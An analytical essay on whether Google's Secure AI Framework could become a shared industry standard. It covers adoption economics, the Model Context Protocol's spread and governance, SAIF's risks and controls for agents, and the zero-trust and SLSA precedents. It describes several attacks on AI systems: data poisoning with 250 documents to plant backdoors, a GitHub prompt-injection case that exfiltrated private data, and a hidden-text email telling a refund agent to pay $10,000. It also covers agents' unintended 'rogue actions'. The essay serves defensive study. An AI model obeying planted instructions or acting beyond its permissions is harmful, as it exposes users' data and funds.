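# Can one company's AI security framework become a shared industry standard?

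## What an AI security framework is, and what would make it a shared standard

An AI security framework is a document that lists the ways people can attack or misuse an AI system and the measures that should protect it. The best known is the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google published in June 2023. Other companies, industry associations and government agencies have issued their own, so firms have several overlapping documents to choose from. With a shared standard, firms would not have to choose, and customers and regulators could ask every supplier for the same things. Whether one company's framework can become that standard depends partly on how good it is, but also on who owns the text, who may change it, and what makes firms follow it when the measures cost money.

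### What there is to protect

An attacker can target roughly four parts of an AI system. The first is the training data, which is the text, images or other material from which the model learns. The second is the weights, the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them, which hold everything the model has learned. The third is the application, the ordinary software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. The fourth applies to agents, which are models that take actions as well as produce text, and consists of the tools that let them read files, query a database or send an email.

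Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. The attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, such as public web pages, and the trained model then has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) overturned that assumption, at least for the model sizes it covers. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

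Prompt injection targets a model that is already in use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so someone who can write into the material can slip in instructions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files into public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A developer's AI assistant read such a file, followed the instructions in it, and used a second tool to send out confidential data from private repositories. Isolating the assistant from the rest of the machine did not help, because the assistant had the access the attackers wanted.

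Model theft means copying a model's weights, the files that training produces. Training a large model is expensive, but anyone who has the files can run the model and train its safeguards away. In March 2023 someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to download the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta could not get the copies back. A thief who cannot reach the files can imitate the model more slowly by sending it a great many questions and training a second model on the answers.

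### Controls, frameworks and kinds of standard

A control is a single protective measure, such as signing model files so that users can detect tampering, or requiring an agent to ask before it deletes anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general cybersecurity catalogue of about 1,000 controls in 20 families. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found no equivalent catalogue for AI as of October 2023.

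An AI security framework organises controls, or the risks they address, and frameworks do this in different ways. Ee and colleagues distinguish functional frameworks, which list the activities an organisation must cover, from lifecycle frameworks, which assign activities to stages from design to operation, and threat-based frameworks, which catalogue what attackers do. Each type has a weakness. For example, a functional framework makes it hard to set priorities, and a threat-based one leaves out accidents. Because of these differences, two frameworks can be awkward to compare even when they agree on everything. The usual remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries in one framework to those in another. Shen and colleagues built one for 38 threats to agents' tool connections, matching each against the risk lists of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The matches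 were often inexact. For instance, a tool that changes its behaviour after a user has approved it partly fits several OWASP categories but matches none exactly.

Any of these documents may become a de facto standard, which is a specification that most of an industry follows although no recognised body has approved it. A formal standard is a text that a recognised body has approved under its voting rules. The main international bodies are ISO and IEC, where national delegations vote. ISO/IEC 27090 is their text on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC and ETSI do the same work in Europe. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Because of that citation, authorities presume that a firm which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Conformity assessment is the check that an organisation meets a standard's requirements.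 The organisation can do the check itself or an outsider can do it, and customers have good reason to trust an outsider's check more.

A neutral host is a non-profit body, such as OASIS Open or the Linux Foundation, that holds a project so that no single company owns it. The host provides a legal home, and usually money and infrastructure. Moving a specification to a host changes its owner but may not change its authors or wording. Approval as a formal standard, by contrast, means that delegates who had no part in the original have voted on the text, often after demanding changes.

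### Five tests

Five tests show how far one company's framework has come towards being a shared standard.

1. No single company owns the text. An owner can change the licence, drop the project or bend it towards its own products, and every rival that builds on the text carries that risk.
2. Rivals vote on changes. A company can give a text away and go on writing it. A vote gives competitors a way to stop a requirement that only one vendor's products satisfy.
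3. Firms that are not the author's customers use it. Customers may follow a framework because it came with the cloud service they bought, in which case their number says more about the author's sales than about the framework.
4. Outsiders check compliance. Endorsing a framework costs about as much as a press release, and without a check nobody can tell the firms that have the controls from the firms that only mention them.
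5. A contract or a law requires it. This gives a reason to act to those firms for which the controls cost more than they save.

A specification can spread very widely and still fail some of these criteria. The last two matter more for some kinds of specification than for others, and the economics of standards helps explain the difference.

### Why connection standards spread by themselves

A product has a network externality when it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. The telephone is the textbook example. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a buyer who will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users. The extra value rises with *y*, but more and more slowly.

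*y* counts only one firm's customers if firms' products do not work together, and all firms' customers if they do. In the formulas below, which leave out production costs, *x* is a firm's own sales, *z* is the sales of all firms together, and *A* is the highest value of *r* among buyers. If buyers' expectations prove correct, the firm earns *x*(*A* − *z* + *v*(*x*)) with an incompatible product and *x*(*A* − *z* + *v*(*z*)) − *F* with a compatible one, where *F* is the fixed cost of redesigning the product and negotiating a standard. Compatibility replaces *v*(*x*) with the larger *v*(*z*), but it does so for competitors too, so not every firm wants it. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even where it would raise total welfare, while firms with small networks favour it. In a later survey, Farrell and Klemperer concluded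 that dominant firms often profit from incompatibility and that firms probably seek it too often.

Timing matters too. In another 1985 paper, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard. In their model, firms move together to the better standard if they all have the same preferences and know it. If they are unsure what the others want, each may wait for another to switch first, and a firm keen enough to move early can then lead the rest to follow.

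For example, suppose firms A and B sell AI assistants and must each decide whether to support a shared protocol for connecting to outside tools. Supporting the protocol costs a firm 2. It brings in 6 if both firms support the protocol, because many toolmakers then write for it, but only 1 if the other firm doesn't. These figures are invented, and each cell lists A's result first.

| | B adopts the protocol | B keeps its own format |
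|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the protocol** | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps its own format** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

There are two stable outcomes: both firms adopt the framework, or neither does. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 5*p* − 1 to A, so A should adopt if *p* is above one in five. Once both have adopted, neither gains by leaving, so no one has to enforce adoption.

### The spread of the Model Context Protocol

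The Model Context Protocol (MCP) followed this pattern closely. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as a way to avoid duplicated work, because every new data source had previously needed its own connector. Connecting five AI applications to ten data sources can take fifty separate connectors, but only fifteen implementations if each application and each source supports a common protocol. The payments company Block and the sales software firm Apollo were among the first users, and several makers of programming tools were working on support.

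Anthropic's rivals were the next to back MCP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on 26 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was still asking the public for advice after that, writing "To MCP or not to MCP, that's the question" in a post quoted in Benzinga's *OpenAI And Microsoft Back MCP Standard For Web-Surfing AI Agents*. Google soon decided to support it. Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic's Model Context Protocol* (2025) is dated 10 April, and Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol" that was fast becoming an open standard.

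Anthropic's part in this fits Katz and Shapiro's theory, since its chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT and it stood to gain from a larger shared network. OpenAI's part fits less well, because the firm with the largest network should have been the one to resist sharing. A likely reason is that the network of tools and data sources mattered more here than the network of chatbot users, and OpenAI had little advantage in tools and data sources to protect.

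Anthropic owned MCP until 9 December 2025, eight months after Google's decision, when it handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (programs that offer a tool or data source to AI applications) and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Download counts include automated installations, so they overstate the number of users. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is better evidence of adoption, because their makers compete with Anthropic. The day after the transfer, Bachman and Berenberg (2025), in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*, called MCP "a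 common standard".

MCP passes the test of use beyond the author's customers easily, then, and it did so before it passed the test of neutral ownership. On rivals' votes the answer is mixed. The maintainers told users in December 2025 that little would change and that the Linux Foundation "will not dictate the technical direction of MCP", as the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) records. The foundation's governing board, which a director from Amazon Web Services has chaired since February 2026|

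, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced, decides on budgets, members and new projects, and leaves the specification to its maintainers.

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats go to individuals rather than companies. The small group of core maintainers who vote on proposals includes employees of rival companies, such as Caitie McCaffrey, who works at Microsoft, and Nick Cooper, whom the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Two lead maintainers, one of them the protocol's co-creator Soria Parra, can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the other core maintainers.

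Later changes made the protocol safer to depend on. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a July 2026 revision that guarantees at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) says the maintainers moved to two releases a year in November, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had 305 members by October, including NIST, though joining does not commit a member to using any of its projects. No law required OpenAI and Google to adopt MCP.

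### Why a list of controls needs a push

A list of security controls doesn't connect one firm's systems to another's. A firm that limits what its agents may do, or screens its training data, pays for the work whether or not its competitors do the same. Suppose a set of controls costs a firm 5. By preventing attacks, the controls save that firm 3 and a second firm another 3, because intruders often move from one company to its partners and a scandal at one supplier puts customers off the rest.

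| | B implements the controls | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A implements the controls** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each firm gets 1 if both adopt the controls and 0 if neither does. But whatever B does, A gets 2 more by not adopting them, and the same is true for B. If B announces that it has adopted the list, A only becomes more comfortable holding back, whereas the same announcement about a protocol would have led A to adopt it too.

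The example applies only to controls that cost a firm more than they save it. Many controls save at least as much as they cost, and a sensible firm will adopt those without a standard. For the rest, one solution is a penalty for going without, such as a fine or a lost contract. In the example, a penalty worth more than 2 makes implementing the control the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Margolis, a critic of the literature on network externalities, argues that ownership and contract can resolve many such effects. A large buyer does something similar when it writes controls into its purchasing terms.

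The other solution is to give the list a network benefit of its own. Suppliers spend a lot of effort answering security questionnaires that differ from customer to customer. If both firms use the same list, and customers accept one audit against it, each firm saves that effort. Once the saving is above 2, a firm whose competitor has implemented the controls does better to implement them too, which makes the choice more like the one about the protocol. But the saving exists only if customers believe the audit, so it depends on outside checking.

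MCP offers some evidence for the difference, because it contains both a way to connect and rules about who may connect. Its first version did not require authentication, the step in which a server establishes who is calling. In March 2025 the maintainers made OAuth 2.1 the mandatory framework for authentication over the web. OAuth is a widely used way to give an application access to an account without handing over the password. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools to anyone without authentication. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database with over 5,000 records.

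All 119 servers that used OAuth and that the researchers could fully test had at least one flaw. A separate audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, though some of those 380 had simpler protection such as a fixed key.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rapid changes in the specification may explain the uneven security, and they are surely part of the reason. Operators also have weak incentives to secure their servers. An operator who leaves out authentication can still offer a working connection, and the harm from a break-in falls partly on the people whose data the server can access. If the large AI applications refused to connect to servers without authentication, operators would need it to keep their users, and this security control would spread the way the protocol does.

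## What Google's Secure AI Framework says

SAIF is a list of risks and controls with advice on how to use it, so unlike MCP it needs active promotion to spread. Google announced it as "a conceptual framework for secure AI systems" and argued that the industry needed clear security standards for AI. It cited two of its earlier security projects, BeyondCorp and SLSA, as precedents. Google's *Why SAIF?* describes the framework as "an externalization of Google's own internal framework" for the AI the company makes and uses.

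The 2023 version had six broad elements. Google added a risk map and a questionnaire in October 2024, and material on agents in 2025.

### The six elements

1. Extend ordinary security to AI. Firms already restrict who can log in, encrypt their data and check the software they install, and they should do the same for models and training data.
2. Watch AI systems for attacks. The security team should monitor what goes into a generative model and what comes out, and work with the staff who deal with abuse.
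3. Automate defences. Attackers will probably use AI to work on a larger scale, so defenders should use it too. An implementation guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, adds that people should still make the important decisions.
4. Use consistent controls across the organisation. If each team picks its own tools, protection is uneven and costs more.
5. Keep testing and adjusting. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, look for weaknesses, and the firm uses what they find to improve its models and its detection tools.
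6. Judge each risk in its business setting. A model that helps decide on medical care needs heavier protection than one that drafts marketing copy.

In Ee and colleagues' terms, this is a functional framework. The guide suggests that a firm first work out what it wants the AI for, then assemble a team that includes lawyers and data scientists as well as security staff, teach the team the basics, and then apply the six elements.

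Under the first element, Google's 2023 advice compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, and suggested adapting the same defences, such as cleaning and limiting the input. This advice has aged badly because programmers can keep database commands and data strictly apart, but nobody can yet do so reliably with language models, as *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) acknowledged.

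### The risk map and its controls

Adkins and Venables (2024) presented the new questionnaire in *SAIF Risk Assessment* as a way to turn SAIF "from a conceptual framework into an actionable checklist". The risk map behind it divides AI development into four components. According to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, the data component covers the sources, filtering and final training set. The infrastructure component covers the code, storage and systems that train and run the model. The model component includes the filters on its inputs and outputs. The application component is the product people use and any agents or tools it calls.

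Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters the system, where someone could notice it and where a firm can reduce it. Poisoned data, for example, can enter before collection or while the data is in storage. Someone may notice it during filtering, or only when the finished model misbehaves, and firms can reduce the risk early in development. Google treats prompt injection as inherent in the models, so it has no such point of entry. For this risk, Google recommends both training models against it and filtering their inputs and outputs.

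Google's *Risks* also assigns each risk to the party that can reduce it. The parties are "Model Creators" (model makers), which train or develop models, and "Model Consumers" (deployers), which build products with them. One firm can be both.

- The maker alone can reduce data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with the model's source, and excessive handling of user data.
- The deployer alone can reduce denial of service, reverse engineering of the model, insecure connected software, insecure model output, and rogue actions, which are things an agent does that its user did not intend.
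- Both can reduce model theft, tampering during deployment, prompt injection, model evasion (small changes to an input that make the model misjudge it), disclosure of sensitive data, and inference of sensitive data.

That makes 15 risks, the same number as in Google's (2025) product guide for Google Cloud customers. Google's *Controls* listed 24 controls in December 2026.

| Group | Controls | Number |
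|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy-enhancing technologies, training data management, training data sanitisation, user data management | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Inventory, access controls, integrity management, secure-by-default tooling | 4 |
| Model | Input validation, output validation, adversarial training and testing | 3 |
| Application | Access management, user transparency, agent user control, agent permissions, agent observability | 5 |
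| Assurance | Red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection, incident response | 4 |
| Governance | User policies, internal policies, product governance, risk governance | 4 |

LatticeFlow AI's *SAIF / Secure AI Framework*, an entry in the outside company's catalogue of AI frameworks, gives different totals of 16 risks and 40 controls. The entry leaves out rogue actions and adds two risks that Google doesn't list, inadequate assurance and inadequate governance. It counts a control once for every risk it addresses, so secure-by-default tooling appears four times. Without the repeats, it lists 22 controls and omits agent user control and agent observability. Anyone who relied on this entry would miss much of what SAIF says about agents.

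Google's own pages are also slightly inconsistent. The risk list makes the maker solely responsible for excessive data handling, but a deployer can apply both of the controls that the control list gives for that risk. The risk list also recommends output validation against insecure model output, but the control list doesn't link the two. These inconsistencies do little harm in a guide, but Google would need to resolve them before an auditor could decide whether a deployer was missing a required control.

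### What the 2025 extension to agents added

Díaz, Kern and Olive published their paper on agents in May 2025. In October, Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* announced an expanded framework, SAIF 2.0, with a risk map for agents. The map, in Google's *Focus on Agents*, traces the steps of an agent's work. The agent takes in a request and other visible context, such as open documents. A model makes a plan, the agent carries it out with tools, stored memories and retrieved documents, and an application displays the result. Planning often runs in a loop, and each pass can bring in new outside text, giving an attacker another chance to insert instructions. If the agent saves such an instruction to memory, the attack can continue in later, unrelated tasks.

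The extension focuses on rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, both of which can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent told to email Mike about a project can pick the wrong Mike and send confidential information to a stranger.

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles. The first is human control. Every agent should have a known set of people in charge, be able to tell their instructions from everything else it reads, and ask them before doing anything critical or irreversible.

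The second principle is limited powers. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. Díaz and colleagues want to limit an agent's access further, to what its current task requires, so that a general assistant cannot delete files while helping with a short story. The agent must also be unable to widen its own permissions.

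The third, observability, means keeping secure records of what the agent received, which tools it used, what it produced and, where feasible, its reasoning. Of the three matching controls in the current list, only the one for observability is labeled "new". Google's risk list already recommended permissions and user approval for agents and plugins, so the extension mainly explains those two in more depth.

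To enforce the principles, Díaz and colleagues recommend two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that intercepts each action and applies fixed rules. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The second layer uses AI: developers train the main model to ignore planted instructions, and smaller models screen its inputs and outputs.

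Each layer has a weakness that the other partly covers. A fixed rule can't easily distinguish an agent emailing a summary to a colleague from one emailing it to a thief. A model can judge the context better, but a new kind of attack may fool it.

### A refund agent in the self-assessment

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The shop did not train the model and uses it through a supplier's online interface. In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone discuss a similar system, "SupportBot 3000", which cancels orders and buys replacements. They consider prompt injection more dangerous there than in a public chatbot because the agent's actions have real consequences.

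Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has 13 questions. The first is about how the organisation uses generative AI, and the next eight are about its data, models and development tools. The last four cover floods of malicious queries, secure design of connected applications, adversarial testing, and whether the organisation builds or deploys agents.

If the shop has everything in order except that it has never tested the agent with hostile inputs, it should expect its report to list six risks. Google shows which questions bear on each risk, and the missing tests bear on five: prompt injection, model evasion, insecure output, sensitive data disclosure, and inference of sensitive data. The sixth, rogue actions, comes from deploying an agent. The controls below come from Google's risk list, and the parties come from its control list.

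| Risk | What could happen at the shop | Controls, and who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An email contains hidden instructions to the agent | Input validation (both), output validation (both), adversarial training and testing (both) |
| Model evasion | Tiny changes to a photo make the model see damage | Adversarial training and testing (both) |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The agent gives one customer another's address | Privacy-enhancing technologies (maker), user data management (both), output validation (both) |
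| Inferred sensitive data | The agent guesses a customer's illness from past orders | Training data management (maker), output validation (both) |
| Insecure model output | A reply contains a link to malware | Output validation (both) |
| Rogue actions | The agent pays a refund that nobody is owed | Agent permissions (deployer), agent user control (deployer), output validation (both) |

Google recommends the assurance controls, such as red teaming, and most of the governance controls for every risk and both parties. The shop can't apply the maker's controls itself, so it has to choose a supplier that applies them, but SAIF provides no certificate or test result to help it choose.

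The general questionnaire's only question about agents is whether the organisation builds or deploys any. A shop would answer yes whether it capped the refunds its agent could pay or let the agent pay out any sum.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a separate questionnaire, has seven questions covering the agent's identity and access, its records, human oversight, the model's built-in safeguards, limits inside the tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection.

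For example, suppose a customer with a $149 order sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to refund $10,000. Screening may catch the text, and if it doesn't, the model may have learned to ignore such instructions. If both fail, a limit in the refund tool can block any payment above the price of the order, or an employee can decline to approve it. The shop could use the records afterwards to find out what happened. The model's maker is mainly responsible for its built-in resistance, and the shop is largely responsible for the rest.

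Human oversight raises a separate problem because the control calls for "user approval" and the agent arguably has two users. The customer who wrote the email would approve the $10,000, so the approval has to come from the shop. The principle of well-defined human controllers suggests this, but the shop has to work it out for itself. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack noticed a related gap in the May 2025 paper. The paper requires an agent's actions to match the user's intent, and Shostack asked whose interests count when a travel company uses Google's model to buy someone a ticket.

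### Advice without a pass mark

Nearly all of SAIF is advice. Díaz and colleagues "recommend controls or techniques for you to consider". Google offers both questionnaires for information only, disclaims liability for their use and does not collect the answers. Those answers depend on how each firm interprets words such as "robust" and "well-scoped".

Two firms can therefore follow SAIF and do different things. Suppose one shop enforces its refund limit in software outside the model, has an employee approve every refund above $50, and tests its agent with simulated attacks once a month. Another writes a sentence about large refunds into the model's instructions, has a manager look over the payments on Fridays, and tested the agent with a few hostile emails before launch. Both can say they have guardrails, human oversight and testing. The second shop's claim to oversight is weak, but the agent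 questionnaire allows a "human-on-the-loop", someone who supervises without approving each action, and sets no minimum for how closely that person must supervise.

Even a careful firm would struggle to find the threshold for human approval, because the guidance describes it in three ways. The control list calls for approval of "any actions" that alter a user's data or that an agent takes on a user's behalf. Díaz and colleagues reserve it for critical or irreversible actions. The agent questionnaire covers oversight of actions that involve critical systems and sensitive data. A $20 refund would probably need approval under the control list but not under Díaz and colleagues' wording. Under the questionnaire, it depends on whether the payment system counts as critical.

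Shostack wanted the paper to be "more clear about who has to do what" and made fun of the principle that an agent's powers must have limitations. He still found the paper useful as a template to which anyone deploying agents could add their own threats and defences.

Google has a reason to write this way. Its implementation guide explains that the necessary controls vary with the use of the AI. A cap on refunds, for example, would be irrelevant to a hospital that uses a model to read scans. But a standard can still require each firm to set its own limit, enforce it outside the model and keep the test results, all of which an auditor could check.

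A few of SAIF's controls are already close to checkable. The inventory control, for instance, covers all the models, data and code in a firm's AI applications, so an auditor could look for running models missing from the inventory. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue has a place for pass-or-fail tests of each framework, but the entry for SAIF is "No evaluation mapping defined yet".

Google's staff have written checkable rules elsewhere, including some for a refund agent. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) demonstrate an attempt to claim $10,000 on a $149 order. They argue that a prompt telling the agent never to refund more than the order total is not a dependable limit, because prompt injection can get around it. By that reasoning, the second shop has no dependable limit on its refunds, though it could still claim to follow SAIF.

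The proposed alternative is a filter outside the model, with four automated tests. Three confirm that it blocks a leaked payment token, a hostile prompt and a $10,000 database update, and the fourth confirms that it allows the correct refund. Because the rule is public, anyone can check it for flaws. For example, the filter looks for the characters "149.00" anywhere in the database command, so it would let through a refund of $9,149.00. This is demonstration code and the mistake is easy to fix, but outsiders could not have found it if the firm had said only that it has robust guardrails.

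### Whether SAIF depends on Google's infrastructure

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) criticizes SAIF as suited only to Google's own technology. It labels the framework "Vendor-specific" and describes it as "architectural guidelines tied to proprietary infrastructure", but gives no example and cites only Google's 2023 summary.

Google's text mostly contradicts Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz. None of the 24 controls names a Google product, and the implementation guide doesn't require one. The 2023 announcement mentions three (Vertex AI, Security AI Workbench and Perspective API), but as examples of how Google applies the fourth element to its own systems. Chuvakin and Stone discuss models that run on a firm's own machines, on phones and in the cloud. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also drew on SAIF to design controls in their method, which they tried out on a chatbot built on Meta's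 Llama model.

The criticism applies more strongly to the detailed instructions that accompany SAIF. Curry and Chuvakin (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, call the framework "technology-agnostic" but report that customers had asked for more detail on how to implement it. Google responded with a guide to its own cloud products. Similarly, Saboo and Dong's demonstration runs on an ordinary computer, but the production version they describe uses Google's paid services. An organization on another company's cloud can apply every control in SAIF, but for most of them it has only a sentence or two of general advice and must work out the settings itself.

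## Google's two precedents: zero trust and SLSA

Google cited two precedents for SAIF: BeyondCorp and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). BeyondCorp changed how Google's employees reach internal systems, and Google credits it with the approach that the industry calls zero trust. SLSA is a specification for recording how software was produced. Both ideas are now used far outside Google, but zero trust spread as a set of principles that Google did not originate, and SLSA spread only after Google handed it to a neutral host and its new maintainers cut it down.

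### Zero trust and BeyondCorp

Companies have traditionally protected their internal systems with a perimeter. Firewalls keep strangers off the company network, and a computer inside it can reach most of what is there. Employees who travel connect their laptops to the network through a virtual private network (VPN). *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) points out that an attacker who gets through the perimeter has fairly easy access to everything behind it.

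Zero trust gives users no extra access for connecting from inside the office. When an accountant opens the finance system from her desk, the system checks who she is, whether the company manages her laptop and has kept it up to date, and whether her job requires those records. She faces the same checks from a café, and so does a thief who plugs a computer into a network socket at the office.

Google started BeyondCorp in 2009 in response to Operation Aurora, a series of attacks on Google and other companies, according to TechTarget. It moved its internal applications onto the public internet, behind a proxy that checks each request, so employees no longer needed the VPN. In a later paper on the design, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explained that Google trusts its own network no more than any other. It sorts access into tiers based on the device, its condition and the person using it.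 Google went on to sell a version to other companies as BeyondCorp Enterprise, which Google Cloud describes in *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*.

### Whether BeyondCorp led to zero trust

Google wrote in its SAIF announcement that BeyondCorp "led to the zero trust principles which are industry standard today". SecurityWeek repeated the claim in its report on SAIF. The claim is hard to accept as stated because of the dates.

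| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Jericho Forum, an international group of security specialists, publicises "de-perimeterization", the idea that firms should stop relying on the edge of the network |
| 2007 | The US Defense Information Systems Agency publishes "black core", a model that protects individual transactions |
| 2009 | Google starts BeyondCorp internally |
| 2010 | John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coins the term "zero trust" |
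| 2013 | The Jericho Forum declares de-perimeterization a "fact" and disbands |
| 2014 | Google publishes its first BeyondCorp paper |

Most of these dates come from *Why tell the story of zero trust?* by Zscaler, which sells zero trust products. But the US government's account traces zero trust to the same origins. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference text, credits black core, the Jericho Forum and Kindervag, and does not mention Google.

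That omission doesn't prove that Google had no influence. BeyondCorp showed that a very large company could work without a privileged internal network, which the Jericho Forum had only argued for, and TechTarget says the 2014 paper gave the idea "a significant boost in recognition". Google has also made a more modest claim in a Google Cloud guide, which calls BeyondCorp "Google's implementation of the zero trust model" and says it draws on ideas from the wider community as well as Google's own experience. This fits the history better, but it makes BeyondCorp a weaker precedent for SAIF, because Google was helping to popularise an idea that already had organised support.

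### From NIST's principles to a federal mandate

NIST's researchers had worked on zero trust since late 2018 with federal agencies, industry and the Federal CIO Council, a body of the US agencies' technology chiefs, according to NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre. *Zero Trust Architecture*, also known by its number, SP 800-207, came out in August 2020. Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
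2. Secure all communication, whichever network it crosses.
3. Grant access for one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. Decide on access with a policy that considers the user, the device and, where useful, their behaviour.
5. Monitor the condition of all the organisation's devices.
6. Authenticate and authorise before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating afterwards.
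7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

They also describe three components that carry out these tenets. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point between the user and the resource lets only approved traffic through.

Zero trust does not require Google's design. Rose and colleagues call it "not a single architecture but a set of guiding principles" and describe four ways to arrange the components, from software on every laptop to a single web portal. An organisation can require each request to meet a list of criteria, or it can score each request and set its own threshold for granting access.

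These choices affect which attacks an organisation detects. Rose and colleagues describe a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A system that remembers past behaviour can raise an alarm when that account requests more than 100. A system that judges each request separately may miss the change, since the employee is allowed to see every one of those records. Rose and colleagues prefer the first system but accept both, so two organisations can follow the same text and respond differently to the same theft.

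This freedom made the principles easy for vendors to support, because none had to copy a rival's product, but it helped buyers less. When NIST surveyed the market for the 2020 text, no vendor sold everything an organisation would need, and products often connected through proprietary interfaces that one company could change at will. Buyers had no standard for checking whether two products worked together. Five years later the market had matured enough for NIST and 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products, though the resulting guide is voluntary.

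The White House compelled federal civilian agencies to move to zero trust. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed it with the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022). The strategy directs the agencies towards "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", and OMB expects the change to take several years. The strategy gives companies that sell to those agencies a reason to support zero trust, but it doesn't bind private firms. It also doesn't require anyone to use BeyondCorp, so Google's competitors could welcome it as readily as Google could.

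### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

SLSA deals with software that comes from someone else. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Packages are produced by a build, in which a computer turns source code into a finished file that users can install. An attacker who tampers with the build can harm every user without touching the source code. This happened to the software company SolarWinds, whose customers, including government agencies, installed the altered product as a routine update.

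SLSA uses provenance, a record of how a build produced a file. A signed provenance record is an attestation, and anyone can use the signature to confirm who made the record and that nobody has changed it since.

For example, suppose that Ana maintains a package that calculates postage, and that an online shop uses it.

1. Ana marks a version of her source code, commit 7c1e, as release 2.4.
2. A hosted build service fetches that commit and builds the package.
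3. The service computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Here it is 9f3a.
4. The service writes a provenance record, which states that it built file 9f3a from commit 7c1e in Ana's repository, and signs the record with a key that Ana doesn't have.
5. The shop's software downloads the package and computes the hash again. It then checks the signature and confirms that the build service and repository are the ones it expects.

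Suppose a thief steals Ana's password for the registry, builds an altered package on a laptop and uploads it as release 2.5. The thief can't produce the build service's signature, so the package fails the shop's check. How hard the check is to get around depends on the build level.

| Build level | Requirement | What it means for Ana's package |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The shop cannot tell how anyone built the package |
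| 1 | Provenance exists | The shop can catch honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit, but the thief can write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | The thief would have to attack the platform or the build itself |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | A malicious script in Ana's build cannot steal the key or interfere with another build |

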